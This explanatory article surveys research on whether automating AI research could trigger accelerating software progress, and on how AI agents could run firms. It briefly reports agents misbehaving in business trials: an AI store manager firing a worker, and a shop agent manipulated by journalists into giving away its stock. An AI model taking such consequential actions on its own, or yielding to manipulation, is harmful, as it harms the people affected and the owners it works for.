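| Efficiency of AI models | Tadepalli, 2026 | Lab staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All the ranges except Eth and Davidson's are 90 or 95 percent intervals. They understate the uncertainty because they don't account for possible errors in each study's measures of progress and effort.

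### What goes wrong

Progress in AI software is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training, while others cover every kind of improvement. If research effort triples each year, they imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1.

Research effort is also hard to count. Language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on image recognition, but a count of papers about language leaves that work out. A count of lab staff leaves out university researchers, whose ideas labs often use. Ho and Whitfill think university research has probably grown more slowly than the labs, so including it would raise r.

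Dividing one growth rate by the other also assumes steady progress. According to *Estimating Idea Production*, this shortcut probably overstates r by a lot in the chess data. Even the more careful chess estimate could be wrong about cause and effect, since rapid improvement in the engines may have led programmers to put in more work.

The choice of unit also affects whether progress looks linear or exponential. Ord points out that chess programs have gained roughly the same number of rating points each year, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. For a lab that automates its own research, the right unit is how much research the software can do, and none of these studies measures that directly.

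Small changes in r can reverse a conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already self-sustaining in today's labs, where people still do part of the work. If r is 1, the feedback sustains itself only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the effect has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising lately. The required figure is inversely proportional to r, so 9 percent would be enough if r were 1.7, which is within most of the ranges in the table.

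### From human researchers to AI ones

All of these estimates come from research that people did or directed. To apply them to an automated lab, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI and computing into a single measure of effort, and make the untested assumption that a given amount of effort produces the same progress whether it comes from people or AI.

Part of r probably carries over from people to AI, since how quickly discoveries run out (β) depends mostly on the subject. But λ could be lower for AI, because a thousand copies of one model might think of the same ideas more often than a thousand people would. If r is 1.2 for people and this duplication reduced λ by a quarter, r would be 0.9 for AI. On the other hand, a machine could absorb far more of what others have found than a person could, as Aghion and colleagues suggest.

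An automated lab would also be far outside past experience. Economists developed the ideas production function for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that the function sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and some discoveries have to follow others. This makes the function especially unreliable just after a lab automates, when its research workforce might grow a thousandfold in a few months.

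We also don't know how many ordinary researchers one exceptionally clever researcher is worth. If one is worth a great many, r could be much higher for AI that keeps getting smarter. But if we also measure progress by intelligence, progress has plausibly been slower than efficiency gains, which would lower r.

AI may also improve only some parts of software, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If two steps of training each use half the computing and AI can improve only one of them, training would become at most twice as efficient, even if that step needed no computing. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow until AI could improve the other step.

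### More AI researchers or more capable ones

The equation so far treats software progress as one quantity, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would also mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

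The table applies Tadepalli's formula, with σ = 0.61, to a lab with 1,000 human researchers. Each entry is the number of human researchers who would produce the same amount of research without AI.

| Tasks AI can do | AI equal to 9,000 researchers | AI equal to 90,000 researchers | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 5,400 | 5,900 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 64,000 | 367,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 | 134 million |

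When AI can do only half the tasks, even an unlimited amount of it adds little, because the tasks left to humans limit output. In the first column, going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks adds nothing, because the lab only spreads the same amount of AI work more thinly. When the number of chips is fixed, the AI workforce grows through greater efficiency, so gains in capability alone can't sustain an acceleration.

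Progress can keep accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the AI workforce and the limit set by human tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for the AI workforce, as in the earlier table, and 3.45 for the human-task limit, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

The capability estimate relies on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work people still do. Tadepalli also attributes just under half of the trend to better software. The 60 percent figure is probably too high, because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which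 much real research lacks.

In simulations that draw each input from its plausible range, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration, because the data are too weak to estimate one. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust and holds in 80 percent of cases. Efficiency is also the larger source of uncertainty, because the four estimates of its growth range from about 9 percent to more than threefold a year.

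The result depends partly on how the model defines capability, which is the range of tasks AI can do. An AI that became better than any person at choosing experiments would count as more efficient, because it could already do that task. The model therefore shows that AI can't sustain an acceleration just by learning to do more of the tasks people do, but it doesn't rule out that smarter AI could. Once AI can do every research task, capability can't increase further, so any acceleration in a fully automated lab would depend on the efficiency return alone.

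### How far an acceleration could go

Even if r is above 1, an acceleration might never come close to the infinite growth in the equations. In those equations, each improvement immediately helps with the next. In a real lab, AI has to design a better system and then train or modify it before that system can start work. Ord calls this delay the generation time and proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

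Suppose every generation takes three months, and successive generations improve software 2-fold, 4-fold and 16-fold. Growth gets faster at every step, but the total improvement is still finite at any date. Progress would seem to be heading for infinity if measured by doubling time, so Ord considers generation time a better guide.

Eth and Davidson expect long training runs to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, because a lab could use some of its efficiency gains to make each run shorter. With a 30-fold gain, for instance, a lab could train a model using ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. Ord accepts that the time between AI generations could fall a long way but thinks each kind of improvement takes some minimum time. AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could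 take decades. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while AI replaced human researchers, continue for a time at a fast but steady rate, and then level off.

How much software could improve before levelling off is also uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) assumes that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after full automation, which would take 6 to 16 years at the recent pace of AI progress. In the first table, a lab with r at 1.2 achieves a million-fold improvement in about eight months. That assumes r doesn't fall along the way, but r must reach zero at any final limit.

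Today's r is therefore weak evidence of how an acceleration would end. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out infinite growth without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve. Progress could also be disruptive without approaching infinity. If automation made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a lab would make a decade of progress every year. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their current generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

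## Whether people or computing power limit an automated lab

AI researchers could propose changes to a model much faster than a lab could test them, because testing a new design usually requires training a model with it, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other runs that didn't directly shape a released model. Even with r above 1 and unlimited AI researchers, a lab might therefore have to wait for chips, data, or the few decisions that people still make better than AI.

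### Thinking and experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research as a combination of two inputs. One is cognitive labour, L, the thinking that people or AI do. The other is computing for experiments, E. Leaving out a constant, software S improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β) F(E, L)^λ

This is the ideas production function with F in place of research effort. F combines the two inputs with an elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily more thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers can rule out bad ideas in advance or test them on small models, which suggests a high σ. But if every promising idea needs a large test in the end, σ is low.

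Suppose AI can replace human researchers completely and the lab gets no new chips. Better software then adds to L but not to E, and growth explodes only under these conditions:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times the weight of thinking in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

If thinking has half the weight in research and σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 2 for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let even a fixed team of human researchers produce one.

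A σ below one still allows some acceleration. If thinking became free and unlimited while experiments stayed the same, research would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), according to Jones and Tonetti's formula, where s is now the share of research costs spent on thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models.

| Thinking's share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
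|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 38 times |
| One half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times | 512 times |

How far σ is below one matters as much as whether it is below one. At σ = 0.5, a lab with infinitely many AI researchers would do at most twice as much research as before. At σ = 0.9, growth still can't explode, but the limit is so high that a lab might make decades of progress before reaching it.

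### Opposite answers from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought per employee between 2014 and 2024, while computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the price of computing halves relative to wages and a lab buys exactly twice as much per employee, the split of its spending between computing and staff stays the same and σ is 1. If the lab buys more than twice as much, σ is above 1.

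The first version of the model counts computing directly and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, if the price of computing halved, a lab would use six times as much of it per employee. Thinking and computing would be good substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an acceleration.

The second version counts experiments instead. Tests at close to full size take more computing as leading models grow, so Whitfill and Wu divide a lab's research computing by the computing it uses to train its models. Measured this way, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because models have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. Yet labs have spent a growing share of their money on computing, as we would expect if they couldn't do without experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value possible in theory. If σ is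 zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. If the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. However, the first version has better data. Nobody outside the labs knows how much computing power they used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always one third of the amount used for training. The exact fraction doesn't affect the results, but a change in it over time would. The assumption also means that the number of full-size experiments a lab could run never changed.

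This makes the second estimate especially fragile. Once the equation holds training computing constant, research computing is constant too, so the estimate reflects only how staff numbers changed with prices. Both estimates also use only 27 observations, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

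Whether computing power limits an automated lab depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a lab can run a thousand times as many useful tests with the same chips. A one-off gain of this kind wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of tests those chips could run would still be fixed. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the supply of useful experiments would grow without more chips.

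Tadepalli's simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* don't resolve whether people or computing power limit an automated lab. They include the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing used for experiments and training. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations, but that share is too high if computing for experiments or training runs short.

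### From algorithms to better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues analyse a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms, without choosing a formula for how thinking and computing combine. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 percent. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, because each step's effect carries over into the next.

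There is also a direct effect of today's algorithms on the search for new ones. It is usually below 1, because progress uses up the easy discoveries. With people and computing fixed, progress accelerates when

direct effect + (algorithms' effect on capability × capability's effect on research) > 1

Suppose that the direct effect is 0.5, that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and that a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent. The loop through AI capability then adds 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), for a total of 0.9. This is below 1, so growth slows. If capability's effect on research were 0.7 instead, the total would be 1.06 and growth would speed up.

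In this framework, a shortage of chips for experiments weakens one of the steps, because the lab gets less research out of a more capable AI. Having to wait for human decisions has the same effect. Human judgement may be becoming less of a limit. In a test at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But a test of individual decisions doesn't show whether AI could choose a lab's research programme for a whole year.

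A lack of data could limit how much better algorithms improve capability. Some researchers argue that most of what is counted as progress in algorithms has come from better data. Filtering web text probably gives a one-time gain, but labs can keep buying or making data for the later stages of training. AI could do some of that work, so data may limit progress less than chips do.

Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that efficiency in the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until a lab had enough chips to use them. But labs may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips each year. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that work well in small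 runs.

The supply of chips can also grow, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely through software, and it depends on building data centres. In the US, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

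### How strong the loop is now

The 15 percent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is based on an estimated r of about 1 and the estimated link between training computing and the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gains about 6.5 points on the index when its training computing rises 2.7-fold, so one point takes roughly 15 percent more computing or an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency. With r at about 1, if that point makes research 15 percent more productive, it produces enough extra progress to keep up the pace.

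To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost no effect on their productivity, a fourfold rise over 16 points works out to 9 percent a point, compounded.

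The true average was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research. If that work has half the weight and σ is 1, making it four times as productive only doubles research output, or about 4 percent per point.

But the benefit to researchers has also risen over time, which the average doesn't show. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The latest point could therefore be worth much more than the average, so the comparison doesn't show that today's labs are safely below the threshold.

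### Acceleration that stays narrow

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the acceleration to sustain itself, so AI could keep getting better at speeding up training runs without getting much better at managing a hospital.

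Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if the benefit they get from better algorithms does not fade too quickly. Suppose the total for the narrow loop is 1.2, but the elasticity of broad capabilities to algorithms falls by 0.3 percent with each 1 percent improvement in algorithms. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.9, so their growth slows while growth in narrow capabilities speeds up.

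Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably start in software, games, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the answer. It might later spread, for instance if AI discovered how to learn new jobs from very few examples. Until then, a lab could make years of progress in months while GDP barely changed. Davidson and colleagues' result depends on the acceleration being broad, because their model uses a single stock of AI workers for software research and for everything else.

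### What the labs and their evaluators report

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They mainly measured how fast Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

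By this measure, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers reduces the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other developers do.

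*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the speed-up isn't explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence against an imminent shortage of chips or human judgement, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The tests also consist of well-specified tasks, so the speed-up could be largely in narrow capabilities.

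Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Then in late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

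The two statements needn't contradict each other, since AI may have contributed to gains that didn't push progress above its trend. The interview is also not a measurement. Of the October figures, only the capability index is comparable with METR's estimate, because it tracks how fast models improve. The 88 percent figure measures how often people take part, which could stay high even if progress doubled. Anthropic may have accelerated more than Google DeepMind, but the companies use different indexes, which could explain part of the gap.

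### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration, and for less of it in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This figure is an interpretation of METR's estimate, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

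The result surprised Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. When they keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date is February 2027. The forecast is later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, so the date depends on how they interpret a few months of data.

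METR ruled out training computing as the explanation, but computing for experiments may have grown too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. One version of the calculation uses the formula

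software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If labour and computing both double, progress is twice as fast. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, which is 46 percent of the gain. Doubling computing alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, or 37 percent of the gain. The remaining 17 percent appears only when both increase, because each makes the other more useful. AI could therefore be the largest single cause of the gain and still account for less than half of it.

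Without extra chips, the same formula implies that AI and people would have to supply 3.5 times as much labour to double software progress, and 66 times as much to raise it tenfold. The formula assumes a σ of 1, so they would need to supply even more if experiments were harder to replace with labour.

### Why faster staff don't mean equally fast progress

Estimates of how much AI helps individual workers vary even more. The AI Futures Project lists an internal Anthropic survey with an average multiplier of 4, a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour, and a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Survey figures are probably too high.

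None of these figures measures the speed-up in AI progress itself. Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress through more productive staff would take roughly ten times the benefit it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that staff working five times as fast would be enough. If the rate of progress is proportional to a power of staff speed, making staff four times as fast would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. The two mostly disagree about how much a lab can do with faster researchers and the same chips.

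The amount of code a lab writes doesn't settle whether people or computing power limit it. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the amount of code only so far. If coding originally took half of everyone's time, for example, the amount could at most double. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers found uses for extra code, but that code may be worth much less than the code they would have written anyway.

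Small differences in these estimates can have practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to judge whether AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

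A lab can pass that threshold without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI doubled the speed of research and then stopped getting better at it, the lab would work twice as fast at first, then slow down as discoveries got harder. The 15 percent test is about how much each further gain in AI adds to research. METR's estimate is consistent with either passing or failing this test.

### Ten thousand mathematicians and one row of chips

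Mathematics is an example of what automated research can do when answers are easy to check. In September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year.

The agents could work in parallel because attempting a proof takes little besides thinking. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so a wrong idea wastes only the computation that produced it. People may still have contributed to the choice of method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

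Suppose the same 10,000 agents worked on AI design, each had one idea a day, and the lab had chips for 100 serious tests a day. After a week they would have 70,000 ideas and results for 700. Twice as many agents would produce twice as many ideas but no more results. Better judgement about which ideas to test, or tests that used fewer chips, would help more than additional agents.

Some AI research is closer to mathematics. For example, a lab can quickly measure whether new code makes a model run faster on a given chip, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found improvements that cut training time for language models by 1 percent. But the gains from such work can be limited. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double its speed. New model designs could bring larger gains, but they are much more expensive to test.

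Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress had roughly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement, and their returns fell much more slowly. Because the model was small and the measure of success was clear, a shortage of chips for huge experiments can't explain why the agents stalled. More capable agents might get further, but the result suggests that a large number of AI agents can run out of good ideas before people do, even where tests are cheap.

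## Whether firms can run without people, and what would change

Growth models usually treat a firm as a list of tasks, so the firm is fully automated once machines can do all of them. But a real firm also has to divide up the work, pass on information, catch mistakes and decide what to do next. The difficulty of coordinating all this is one reason firms don't grow without limit. If AI coordinates better than people, full automation could change how large firms are and how many survive. If it coordinates worse, firms may need people long after AI can do each task on its own.

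### A firm made of copies

In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies in which AI does every job, including the chief executive's. He is 25 percent sure that this picture is roughly right. He argues that such firms would gain more from how easily software can be copied than from the intelligence of each AI.

Firms today have to find, hire and train each excellent engineer, whereas an automated firm could copy its best one for the price of the computing. Because thousands of copies would share the cost of training, it would be worth giving them far deeper expertise than any person has. The firm could also copy a whole team that works well together, or even itself. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks the best companies fail to take over every market because they cannot replicate themselves.

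Copies could also share what they learn without losing any of it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees only summaries of what happens in the company, but a central AI could take in every customer conversation and engineering decision. Copies of that AI could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every change to its code. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI alone, since one good decision could earn billions.

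### Why one firm doesn't make everything

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding suppliers, agreeing on terms and enforcing them is costly. A firm therefore grows until organising more work internally would cost more than buying it on the market. Patel expects AI copies to lower internal costs so much that firms become far larger. But AI could also make it cheaper to find suppliers and write contracts, which would favour smaller firms.

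Coordination still takes work when AI agents can be copied perfectly, because the messages the copies send have to be read. If 1,000 agents all report to one another, they need 999,000 one-way links. If they all report to a central AI, they need only 1,000, but that AI must process every report. Adding computing power eases this limit but costs money.

Prices pose a different problem. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all the local knowledge an economy needs, such as which trucks are half empty today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply this to a head office with two local managers, who might run cafés. Central ownership multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, because head office can coordinate the branches. Local ownership gives managers a different reason to work hard, since they could keep a fraction α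 of that value if they fell out with head office. Central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could keep half the value by themselves, central ownership would have to multiply that value by more than 2.5 to beat local ownership. When only the local manager can hold the local knowledge, local ownership is always better. AI weakens the case for local ownership by turning such knowledge into data that head office can use. Full automation could weaken it further, because AI copies with no income of their own to protect wouldn't need α as an incentive.

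Even so, a firm that made its own steel, chips and electricity and never traded them would have no market prices to judge its efficiency by. Patel accepts this. He expects profits and losses to remain the check on a firm's internal plans, and doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable.

Aghion and colleagues expect AI to make firms less centralised. A boss who delegates gets more initiative from staff but loses some control. AI makes staff easier to monitor, so the boss has to delegate more to keep them motivated. It also makes bad decisions easier to reverse, so delegating is less risky. They therefore expect fewer layers of management and more outsourcing to self-employed people. Firms would still exist, because some projects are too expensive or risky for one person, and no contract can cover everything.

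These predictions are about firms with human staff. The argument about motivation no longer applies if AI workers don't need to be motivated, but an automated firm would still have more reason to delegate decisions that are easy to reverse, because a central AI could undo mistakes instead of approving every decision in advance.

### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model firms that can hire people, AI agents or both. All three work at Google DeepMind. Their model separates competence, which is how well an agent does tasks, from coordination, which is how well it works with others. In their main example, a firm with n agents produces

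output per agent = competence × e^(1.75n/(1+n)) × (1+n)^(c−1)

where c is the agents' average coordination score. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last term is the cost of working with more colleagues, which keeps growing as long as c is below 1. The most productive size is therefore 1.75/(1−c) − 1. Human specialists in the example have a c of 0.75, which makes the best size six.

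A firm's competence depends mostly on its weaker skill. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 when working alone, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 at both tasks would beat every specialist working alone but lose to a team of them, if it coordinated no better than they did. This helps explain why AI can do very well on tests of individual ability without replacing many firms.

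The example also has coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. Measured in units of the cost of running one AI agent, they would earn 0.70 working alone but 2.41 in a firm. When AI merely matches the average person, specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, because cheap AI copies increase supply and lower prices. Nobody loses their job. If AI then becomes better than everyone at both tasks but no better at coordination, coordinators' pay falls to 0.48 and specialists' to 0.39. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

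### Why the change could be abrupt

Better coordination affects the size of firms much more than their productivity. The table shows the formula's results with competence held constant.

| Coordination score (c) | Most productive firm size | Output per agent (c at 0.75 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 2.0 |
| 1.01 | No limit | 2.4 with a million agents |

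Once c passes 1, larger firms are always more productive, so in a large enough market one giant AI firm can undercut all the others. A tiny improvement in coordination could therefore turn an industry of many firms into one dominated by a single firm. But total output wouldn't jump in the same way, because a million-agent firm with c at 1.01 produces only 22 percent more per agent than a 174-agent firm with c at 0.99.

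People could lose their jobs suddenly well before that threshold. In one version of the example, twelve specialists work in separate, all-human firms and can earn as much elsewhere as an AI agent costs to run. If AI's task scores are 4 and its coordination gradually improves, all twelve keep their jobs until c reaches about 0.85. AI firms then produce as much per agent as human teams, about 13.8 units, and undercut the all-human firms, so all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. If people and AI instead work in the same firm and only AI's task scores improve, the firm replaces its specialists gradually.

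Imas and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, so 0.85 isn't a forecast. The model also lets a firm rent any number of AI agents at a fixed price, but in practice a giant firm would probably drive up the price of computing. Imas and colleagues add that regulation and competition between AI suppliers would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

Today's agents seem to be far below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that put the comparable figure between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only 39 to 60 percent. They think these estimates understate the value of AI teams because they don't count the time that teams save.

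### AI agents in charge of a business

The startup Andon Labs has run several public trials of AI-managed businesses. The latest, which Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, began on 30 November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses without human help, and each business had $1,000 and a bank account. The agents could build websites, advertise and create more agents, but couldn't send unsolicited sales messages.

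All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 on average, but it spent little and sold nothing. Many human founders would also lose money in their first three days, so the trial is weak evidence about whether AI could build a profitable firm over a year. It does show that models with strong scores on coding and reasoning tests didn't quickly win paying customers.

Longer trials found problems with memory. In April, Andon Labs put a Gemini agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating, while people made and served the food. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of that spending was for setup, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber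 gloves and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish. Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited memory, which made it forget earlier orders.

At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten its lateness policy and needed a reminder. In another trial, Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an agent running a shop in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Firms have to deal with customers who try to cheat them, but few tests of task ability include such customers.

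AI does better on work that someone else has already defined. Imas and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 GDPval test, in which leading models matched or beat experienced professionals on 48 to 71 percent of self-contained assignments from 44 occupations. In tests by the company Mercor covering banking, consulting, law and medicine, models scored 67 percent on single-step tasks and 24 percent on work with many steps. AI has improved quickly since, so the exact scores are probably out of date. The tests don't require an AI to find a client, agree on what the client wants or get paid.

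Kim and Koning, cited by Imas and colleagues, found that startups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar startups of the same age and have fewer layers of management. Established firms that adopt AI seem to move staff out of routine work without cutting total headcount.

### Teams of AI agents

Patel's argument depends on copies working well together. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Avalon-M1* with an AI chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. All the agents were copies of the same model, and training rewarded them only for the group's result. On a test of mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8 percent for a single agent to 39.0 percent for the group. The average gain across 16 tests was only 3.6 points, and groups didn't help with coding.

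Most of that gain came from more computing. A single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole group achieved about four-fifths of the improvement, though it took three times as long. Two models without the group training did worse in groups than alone on 12 of the 16 tests. So copies of a model don't automatically coordinate well, but labs can train them to.

Although the agents could read everything the others wrote, they relied increasingly on team leaders during training, and team leaders' share of hires in software projects rose from about 1 to 11 percent. This suggests that even identical agents who can see all of one another's work benefit from a hierarchy. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) likewise found that 100 agents did better in several medium-sized teams than in one large team. In the model of Imas and colleagues, a best team size below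 100 implies that c is below about 0.98.

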